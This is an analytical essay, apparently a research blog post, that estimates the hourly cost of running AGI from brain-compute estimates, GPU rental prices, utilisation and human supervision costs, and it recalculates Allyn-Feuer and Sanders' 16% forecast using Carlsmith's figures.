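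Even a model that never failed would cost about $13 per human-equivalent hour if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each task. Cheaper chips wouldn't reduce this cost. An AGI might, because an AI that can do nearly all of a person's cognitive work should also be able to check that work. The people responsible for the work might still want to check it themselves, though.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also compares human and AI costs, but leaves out the cost of checking the work. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These averages include tasks the agents failed. If Claude succeeded half the time, each success would cost $4.78, still less than a fifth of the human price.

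Long projects need supervision too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week research project in which an agent designed and tested neural networks. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and tens of millions of tokens. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the GPU time would cost about $6,600, and at GPT-5's prices the tokens would cost a few hundred dollars at most. A researcher also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems while the agent was active. If the researcher did this on all 50 working days, the supervision would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour, probably more than everything else combined. The study does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

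The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. METR times skilled contractors who have never seen the project, so it says its task lengths are probably too long for people who already know the job. On a few real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, an agent that costs $13 per hour of a contractor's work would cost $65 to $234 per hour of a maintainer's work.

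### How prices differ from costs

The price of a token can be far above the cost of the hardware that produces it. Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 could generate about 400,000 tokens a second for users who sent 8,000-token prompts and received 1,000-token replies. If each chip costs $5 an hour, the rack costs $360 an hour, and the hardware for a thousand such requests costs about 25 cents. At GPT-5's listed prices, the same thousand requests cost $20.

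Profit explains at most part of that 80-fold gap. GPT-5 is probably several times larger than Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI's estimate assumes the rack is always fully used. OpenAI also has to pay for research, training, staff and free users. But a competitor selling a similar model could charge far less than OpenAI and still cover its hardware costs, so token prices are a poor measure of how much computing a task needs.

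Subscriptions can instead lower the hourly price. A customer who pays a fixed monthly fee and runs agents all day may use more computing than the fee covers, with lighter users or investors paying the difference. Anthropic's $13 a day adds up to around $200 a month, which only its most expensive subscription would cover, according to Tom's Hardware. In spring 2026, Microsoft announced that GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, would start charging by usage instead of by request, so longer jobs would cost more. Heavy users who had been paying too little would then pay more per hour, even if the hardware cost stayed the same.

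## How far the hourly cost moves when the assumptions change

An AGI's hourly cost has to be estimated by multiplying the computing power it needs by the price of that power. The table below combines five estimates of the computing power with three prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the first two prices in 2023, assuming for both that the machines deliver their full 16-bit speed. The third price is based on the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reports for completed H100 rentals in October 2026, which comes to $6.92 per useful petaflop-hour at 16 bits and 40% utilisation.

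| Petaflops needed | Source of the estimate | CS-2 lease, $36.50 | H100 as priced in 2023, $2.50 | H100 in late 2026, $6.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Carlsmith, bottom of the plausible range | $0.37 | $0.03 | $0.07 |
| 1 | Carlsmith, best guess | $36.50 | $2.50 | $6.92 |
| 100 | Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | $3,650 | $250 | $692 |
| 100,000 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | $3.65 million | $250,000 | $692,000 |
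| 1,000,000 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | $36.5 million | $2.5 million | $6.92 million |

The cost rises by a factor of 100 million down each column but varies by a factor of 15 at most across each row, and most of that variation is due to the CS-2. The late-2026 price is nearly three times the 2023 price, mainly because it allows for utilisation, while the rent itself is only 10% higher.

The widest published range for the brain, which AI Impacts used, has a much higher top end. It runs from 10^13.5 to 10^25 operations per second. At $2.50 an hour for each petaflop per second, that would cost between 8 cents and $25 billion an hour.

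### Changing one input at a time

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give $1 million an hour as their summary figure, which corresponds to 400,000 petaflops at $2.50 per petaflop-hour. Each row of the next table changes one assumption in that estimate and keeps the rest the same.

| Input | Change | New hourly cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | Carlsmith's best guess, 1 petaflop | $2.50 | ÷ 400,000 |
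| Brain estimate | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range, 100 petaflops | $250 | ÷ 4,000 |
| Neuron complexity | Drop the factor of 1,000 | $1,000 | ÷ 1,000 |
| Firing rate | Drop the factor of 100 | $10,000 | ÷ 100 |
| Price | Cost of owning a GB300, $0.92 per peak petaflop-hour | $370,000 | ÷ 2.7 |
| Price | November 2026 rent of a B300, $4.82 | $1.9 million | × 1.9 |
| Price | CS-2 lease, $36.50 | $14.6 million | × 15 |
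| Utilisation | 40% instead of 100% | $2.5 million | × 2.5 |
| Utilisation | 20% instead of 100% | $5 million | × 5 |
| Precision | 8 bits instead of 16 on an H100 | $500,000 | ÷ 2 |
| Precision | 4 bits instead of 16 on a GB300 | $170,000 | ÷ 6 |

The first four rows overlap because neuron complexity and firing rate are both part of the brain estimate. Dropping both factors leaves 4 petaflops, which cost $10 an hour. Replacing both with the figure from the Branch-ELM, the small network that imitates a cortical neuron, lowers the cost to about $16,000 an hour.

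The effects of the hardware inputs partly cancel out. Suppose the AGI runs on H100s at the October 2026 rent, with 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. The rent multiplies the cost by 1.1, utilisation multiplies it by 2.5 and precision halves it, so an hourly cost of $1 million becomes about $1.4 million.

Rents can change a lot in a year. Asianet Newsable reports that the rent of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, rose 160% during 2026, which would raise a cost of $1 million an hour to $2.6 million. Over shorter periods the changes are small, and prices of different chips can move in opposite directions. In the week to 28 November, the price of a B200 rose 4.7% while that of a B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes.

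Utilisation has more room to go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes how a call-centre consultancy rented a machine to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its coding agents. The machine cost $18.37 an hour on demand, or $9.19 at the spot rate, under which the provider can take it back at short notice. On the firm's usual mix of work, it wrote at most 213 tokens a second. In September, the agents had read about 36 new tokens for every token they wrote, along with nearly 1,000 tokens that the system had already processed and stored. If the test had the same mix, the arithmetic was

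213 × 37 × 32 billion = about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, or 0.25 petaflops.

The four chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 4 petaflops, so utilisation was roughly 6%, not counting attention. At the on-demand rental price, a useful petaflop-hour cost about $72, twice the CS-2's price per petaflop-hour. At this utilisation, an AGI would cost about $16 million an hour instead of $1 million.

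A single rented machine is close to the worst case, because it can't spread its work over thousands of users as a large operator can. According to Tom's Hardware, the same work would cost $184 to $223 a day through DeepSeek's own service, compared with $441 on the rented machine. But the test shows that utilisation alone can change the cost about as much as the choice between a CS-2 and an H100.

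### How much of the uncertainty comes from each input

The hourly cost is a product of its inputs, so the inputs are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. If the inputs are independent, the variance (a standard measure of spread) of the total is the sum of their variances. If a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its variance is the square of the range's width, divided by 12.

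The need in the first table runs from 0.01 to 1,000,000 petaflops, which is eight orders of magnitude. The price runs from $2.50 to $36.50, a factor of 14.6, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude:

- need: 8² ÷ 12 = 5.33;
- price: 1.2² ÷ 12 = 0.12;
- share due to the need: 5.33 ÷ (5.33 + 0.12) = 97.8%.

Knowing the price exactly would therefore remove only about 2% of the variance. Adding utilisation and precision as separate inputs makes little difference. If utilisation could be anywhere from 5% to 50% and precision could change the cost by a factor of six, the amount of compute needed would still account for 95% of the variance.

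The result depends on the width of the range for the need, and people who trust different estimates will choose different widths.

| Range for the need | Orders of magnitude | Share of variance due to the need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' full range for the brain | 11.5 | 99% |
| All five rows of the first table | 8 | 98% |
| Carlsmith's plausible range | 4 | 92% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range for the brain | 1 | 41% |

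In the last row, price is the larger source of uncertainty. The choice between a CS-2 and an H100 looks so important in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' cost calculation because the two machines differ by a factor of 15, while the paper's range for the brain covers a factor of ten.

An even spread is a strong assumption, because it treats 0.01 petaflops and 1,000,000 petaflops as equally believable, and hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks they are. The computing requirement and the price also stop being independent at the top of the range, since an order for a million petaflops would push up the price of chips. Neither problem is large enough to change the ranking. The price would have to be uncertain by a factor of 100 million to contribute as much variance as the requirement, which spans eight orders of magnitude.

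### What it would take to reach $1 million or $25

Dividing a target hourly cost by the price of a petaflop-hour gives the number of petaflops at which an AGI would cost that much to run. The table does this for $1 million, for the $25 wage threshold, and for the $8 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest might remain for running costs after paying for training and a robot body.

| Price per useful petaflop-hour | Petaflops at $1 million | Petaflops at $25 | Petaflops at $8 |
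|---|---|---|---|
| $36.50 (CS-2) | 27,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| $6.92 (H100, late 2026) | 145,000 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| $2.50 (H100, 2023 assumption) | 400,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| $0.025 (a hundredfold improvement) | 40 million | 1,000 | 320 |

An AGI would cost $1 million an hour on H100s only if it needed about 1.4 × 10^20 to 4 × 10^20 operations per second. If it needed far fewer, bad hardware choices couldn't raise the cost that high. At 100 petaflops, reaching $1 million an hour would take a price of $10,000 per petaflop-hour, over 1,400 times the late-2026 figure, or H100s rented at the October rate and running at 0.03% utilisation, which is lower than when serving a language model to one person at a time.

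A need that large is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. Brain cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain can use at most about 10^20 ATP molecules each second. At $2.50, an AGI costing $1 million an hour would perform about four operations for every ATP molecule that a brain uses. Carlsmith treats neither this limit nor the one from Landauer's principle as strict, and an AGI could be less efficient than a brain.

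In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a rough probability for each range of computing power. The probabilities are for a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse, each doing roughly the job its counterpart does in the brain. The costs in the table assume $2.50 per petaflop-hour.

| Operations per second | Probability | Cost per hour | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | under 2.5 cents | One operation covers several spikes, or neurons fire less than once every ten seconds on average |
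| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 2.5 cents to $2.50 | About one operation per spike is enough, and learning adds little |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | $2.50 to $250 | Learning and the details of neurons raise the total by up to 100 times |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | $250 to $2.5 million | Synapses need updating at every time step, or neurons are as hard to imitate as the largest networks suggest |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | over $2.5 million | The arguments from energy are wrong, or the brain's chemistry is very hard to reproduce with arithmetic |

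If the probability within each range is spread evenly on a log scale, such a model has a 60% chance of costing $25 an hour or less at the 2023 price, and a 7% chance of costing $1 million an hour or more. At the late-2026 price, the chances are 53% and 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated what an AGI would need, rather than a model of the brain. They gave a 10% chance that it would need 10 petaflops or less and a 50% chance that it would need 10^21 operations per second or more.

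Getting below $25 an hour is much harder if an AGI's computing needs are in the upper ranges. A system that needed 100 petaflops would require a price of 25 cents per petaflop-hour, a tenth of the 2023 assumption, and one that needed 100,000 would require a fortieth of a cent. Electricity alone costs too much for the second case on anything like current chips. A GB300 uses 15 to 28 cents of electricity to deliver a useful petaflop for an hour at 16 bits, so even if the chips, buildings and staff were free, $25 would pay for only about 90 to 170 petaflops.

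These thresholds are for an AGI that works at a person's pace. At the late-2026 price, the threshold rises from 3.6 petaflops to 36 for an AGI that works ten times as fast, or to 18 if half of its attempts fail.

### Rebuilding the 16% estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that the running cost of an AGI will be below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that people have found suitable algorithms and ways to train them. They get this number by combining their ten equally likely bands for the need with a second set of probabilities, for how much more computing a dollar will buy than it did in 2023:

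- no more than in 2023: 2%;
- about 10 times as much: 50%;
- about 100 times as much: 40%;
- about 1,000 times as much: 6%;
- 10,000 times as much or more: 2%.

The next table gives the hourly cost for each combination of hardware outcome and band in the five lowest bands, starting from $2.50 per petaflop-hour. In the five higher bands, none of the listed hardware outcomes brings the hourly cost down to $25.

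| Operations per second (10% each) | Same as 2023 (2%) | 10 times (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.025 | $0.0025 |
| 10^17 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10^19 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10^20 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |

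Adding up the combinations that cost less than $25 gives:

- 10^16: 10% × 98% = 9.8%;
- 10^17: 10% × 48% = 4.8%;
- 10^18: 10% × 8% = 0.8%;
- 10^19: 10% × 2% = 0.2%;
- total: 15.6%, which rounds to 16%.

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the lowest band, so the published estimate depends mostly on a guess that there is a 10% chance an AGI will need no more than 10 petaflops. If that chance were 20%, with the extra 10 percentage points taken from the highest band, the total would be 25.4%.

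Five combinations cost exactly $25, and the total of 15.6% counts them all as failures. This may be due to rounding, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give costs to one significant figure in their table, so $25 appears as $30. They also put a question mark next to the combination of a 10^16 need and 2023 hardware. Each hardware outcome occurs once among the five combinations, so their combined probability is 10% × 100%, or 10%. Counting them as successes raises the estimate from 15.6% to 25.6%.

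The paper supports both readings. Its heading specifies a cost below $25, which excludes the borderline cases. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe the 16% as the chance that costs fall by five orders of magnitude *or more*. From $2.5 million, the top of their H100 range, a fall of exactly five orders of magnitude gives $25, so the borderline cases should count. They also give two versions of their spread of computing needs. The chance that an AGI will need a thousandth of a brain's computing power or less is 20% in the first version, which leads to 15.6%, and about 30% in the second, which leads to 25.6%.

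A better reason for keeping the lower number is that if only $8 of the $25 is available for running costs, the $25 combinations fail and the $2.50 ones still succeed, which again gives 15.6%. Any limit above $2.50 and below $25 gives the same result, because the costs in the table rise by factors of ten.

An AGI is unlikely to need exactly 10^17 operations per second, so it makes sense to smooth out the steps. If each band spreads evenly around its central figure, half of each borderline case falls below $25 and the estimate is 20.6%. Every tenfold reduction in the compute needed or its price then adds about ten percentage points. For example, replacing the two adjustments for neurons with the Branch-ELM's figure lowers the compute needed about 60-fold and raises the estimate to 39%. Starting from the late-2026 price instead of $2.50 would subtract about four points, but that price reflects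 a temporary chip shortage and is a poor basis for a 2043 forecast.

The amount of compute needed is again the main source of uncertainty, accounting for 94% of it in this forecast. Its variance on a log scale is 8.25, compared with 0.53 for hardware progress. With the smoothed bands, the chance of success is 15% if hardware is guaranteed to improve tenfold and 25% if it is guaranteed to improve a hundredfold.

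### Using Carlsmith's estimate instead

The ten bands are centred between 10^20 and 10^21 operations per second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for the brain. The simplest test is to centre them on Carlsmith's median of about 10^15 instead, keeping the even spread over ten orders of magnitude and the same hardware probabilities. The computation required then ranges from 10^10 to 10^20 operations per second. With hardware ten times as good as in 2023, $25 an hour buys 10^17 operations per second, which is enough in 70% of cases. Averaged over all the hardware outcomes, the chance that $25 an hour is enough is 76%.

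Carlsmith's own probabilities lead to almost the same answer. From the table of five ranges, the chance that $25 is enough is 60% with 2023 hardware, 75% with a tenfold improvement, 80% with a hundredfold, 85% with a thousandfold and 90% with a ten-thousandfold. Weighting these by the chance of each hardware outcome gives

(0.02 × 60%) + (0.50 × 75%) + (0.40 × 80%) + (0.06 × 85%) + (0.02 × 90%) = 77.6%.

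That calculation assumes an AGI needs the same computing power as a model of the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that it might need up to about 100,000 times more or less. Combining their uncertainty about AGI with Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain gives about 68%, if each of the two open-ended ranges spans a factor of 100.

Carlsmith's probabilities also assume that the hardware never wastes time multiplying by zero. Ordinary AI chips do, and Carlsmith cites an estimate by Cerebras that 50 to 98% of their multiplications are wasted this way. Cerebras sells a chip that avoids the problem, so it has a reason to give a high figure. Even if the waste is 98%, which makes the required computing power 50 times larger, the chance of an hourly cost below $25 is still 57%.

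| Assumption about the need | Chance of costing less than $25 an hour by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, borderline cases fail | 16% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, smoothed | 21% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, borderline cases succeed | 26% |
| Branch-ELM in place of both neuron adjustments | 39% |
| Carlsmith's probabilities, 98% of multiplications wasted | 57% |
| Carlsmith's probabilities plus uncertainty about AGI | 68% |
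| Even spread centred on Carlsmith's median | 76% |
| Carlsmith's probabilities | 78% |

Changing the 16% has a smaller effect on the overall forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply it by nine other probabilities to get their 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Replacing it with 78% raises the product to 1.9%. If AGI needed less computation, it would also be easier to produce enough chips and electricity, a step they give a 46% chance. If that step were also certain, the product would be about 4%.
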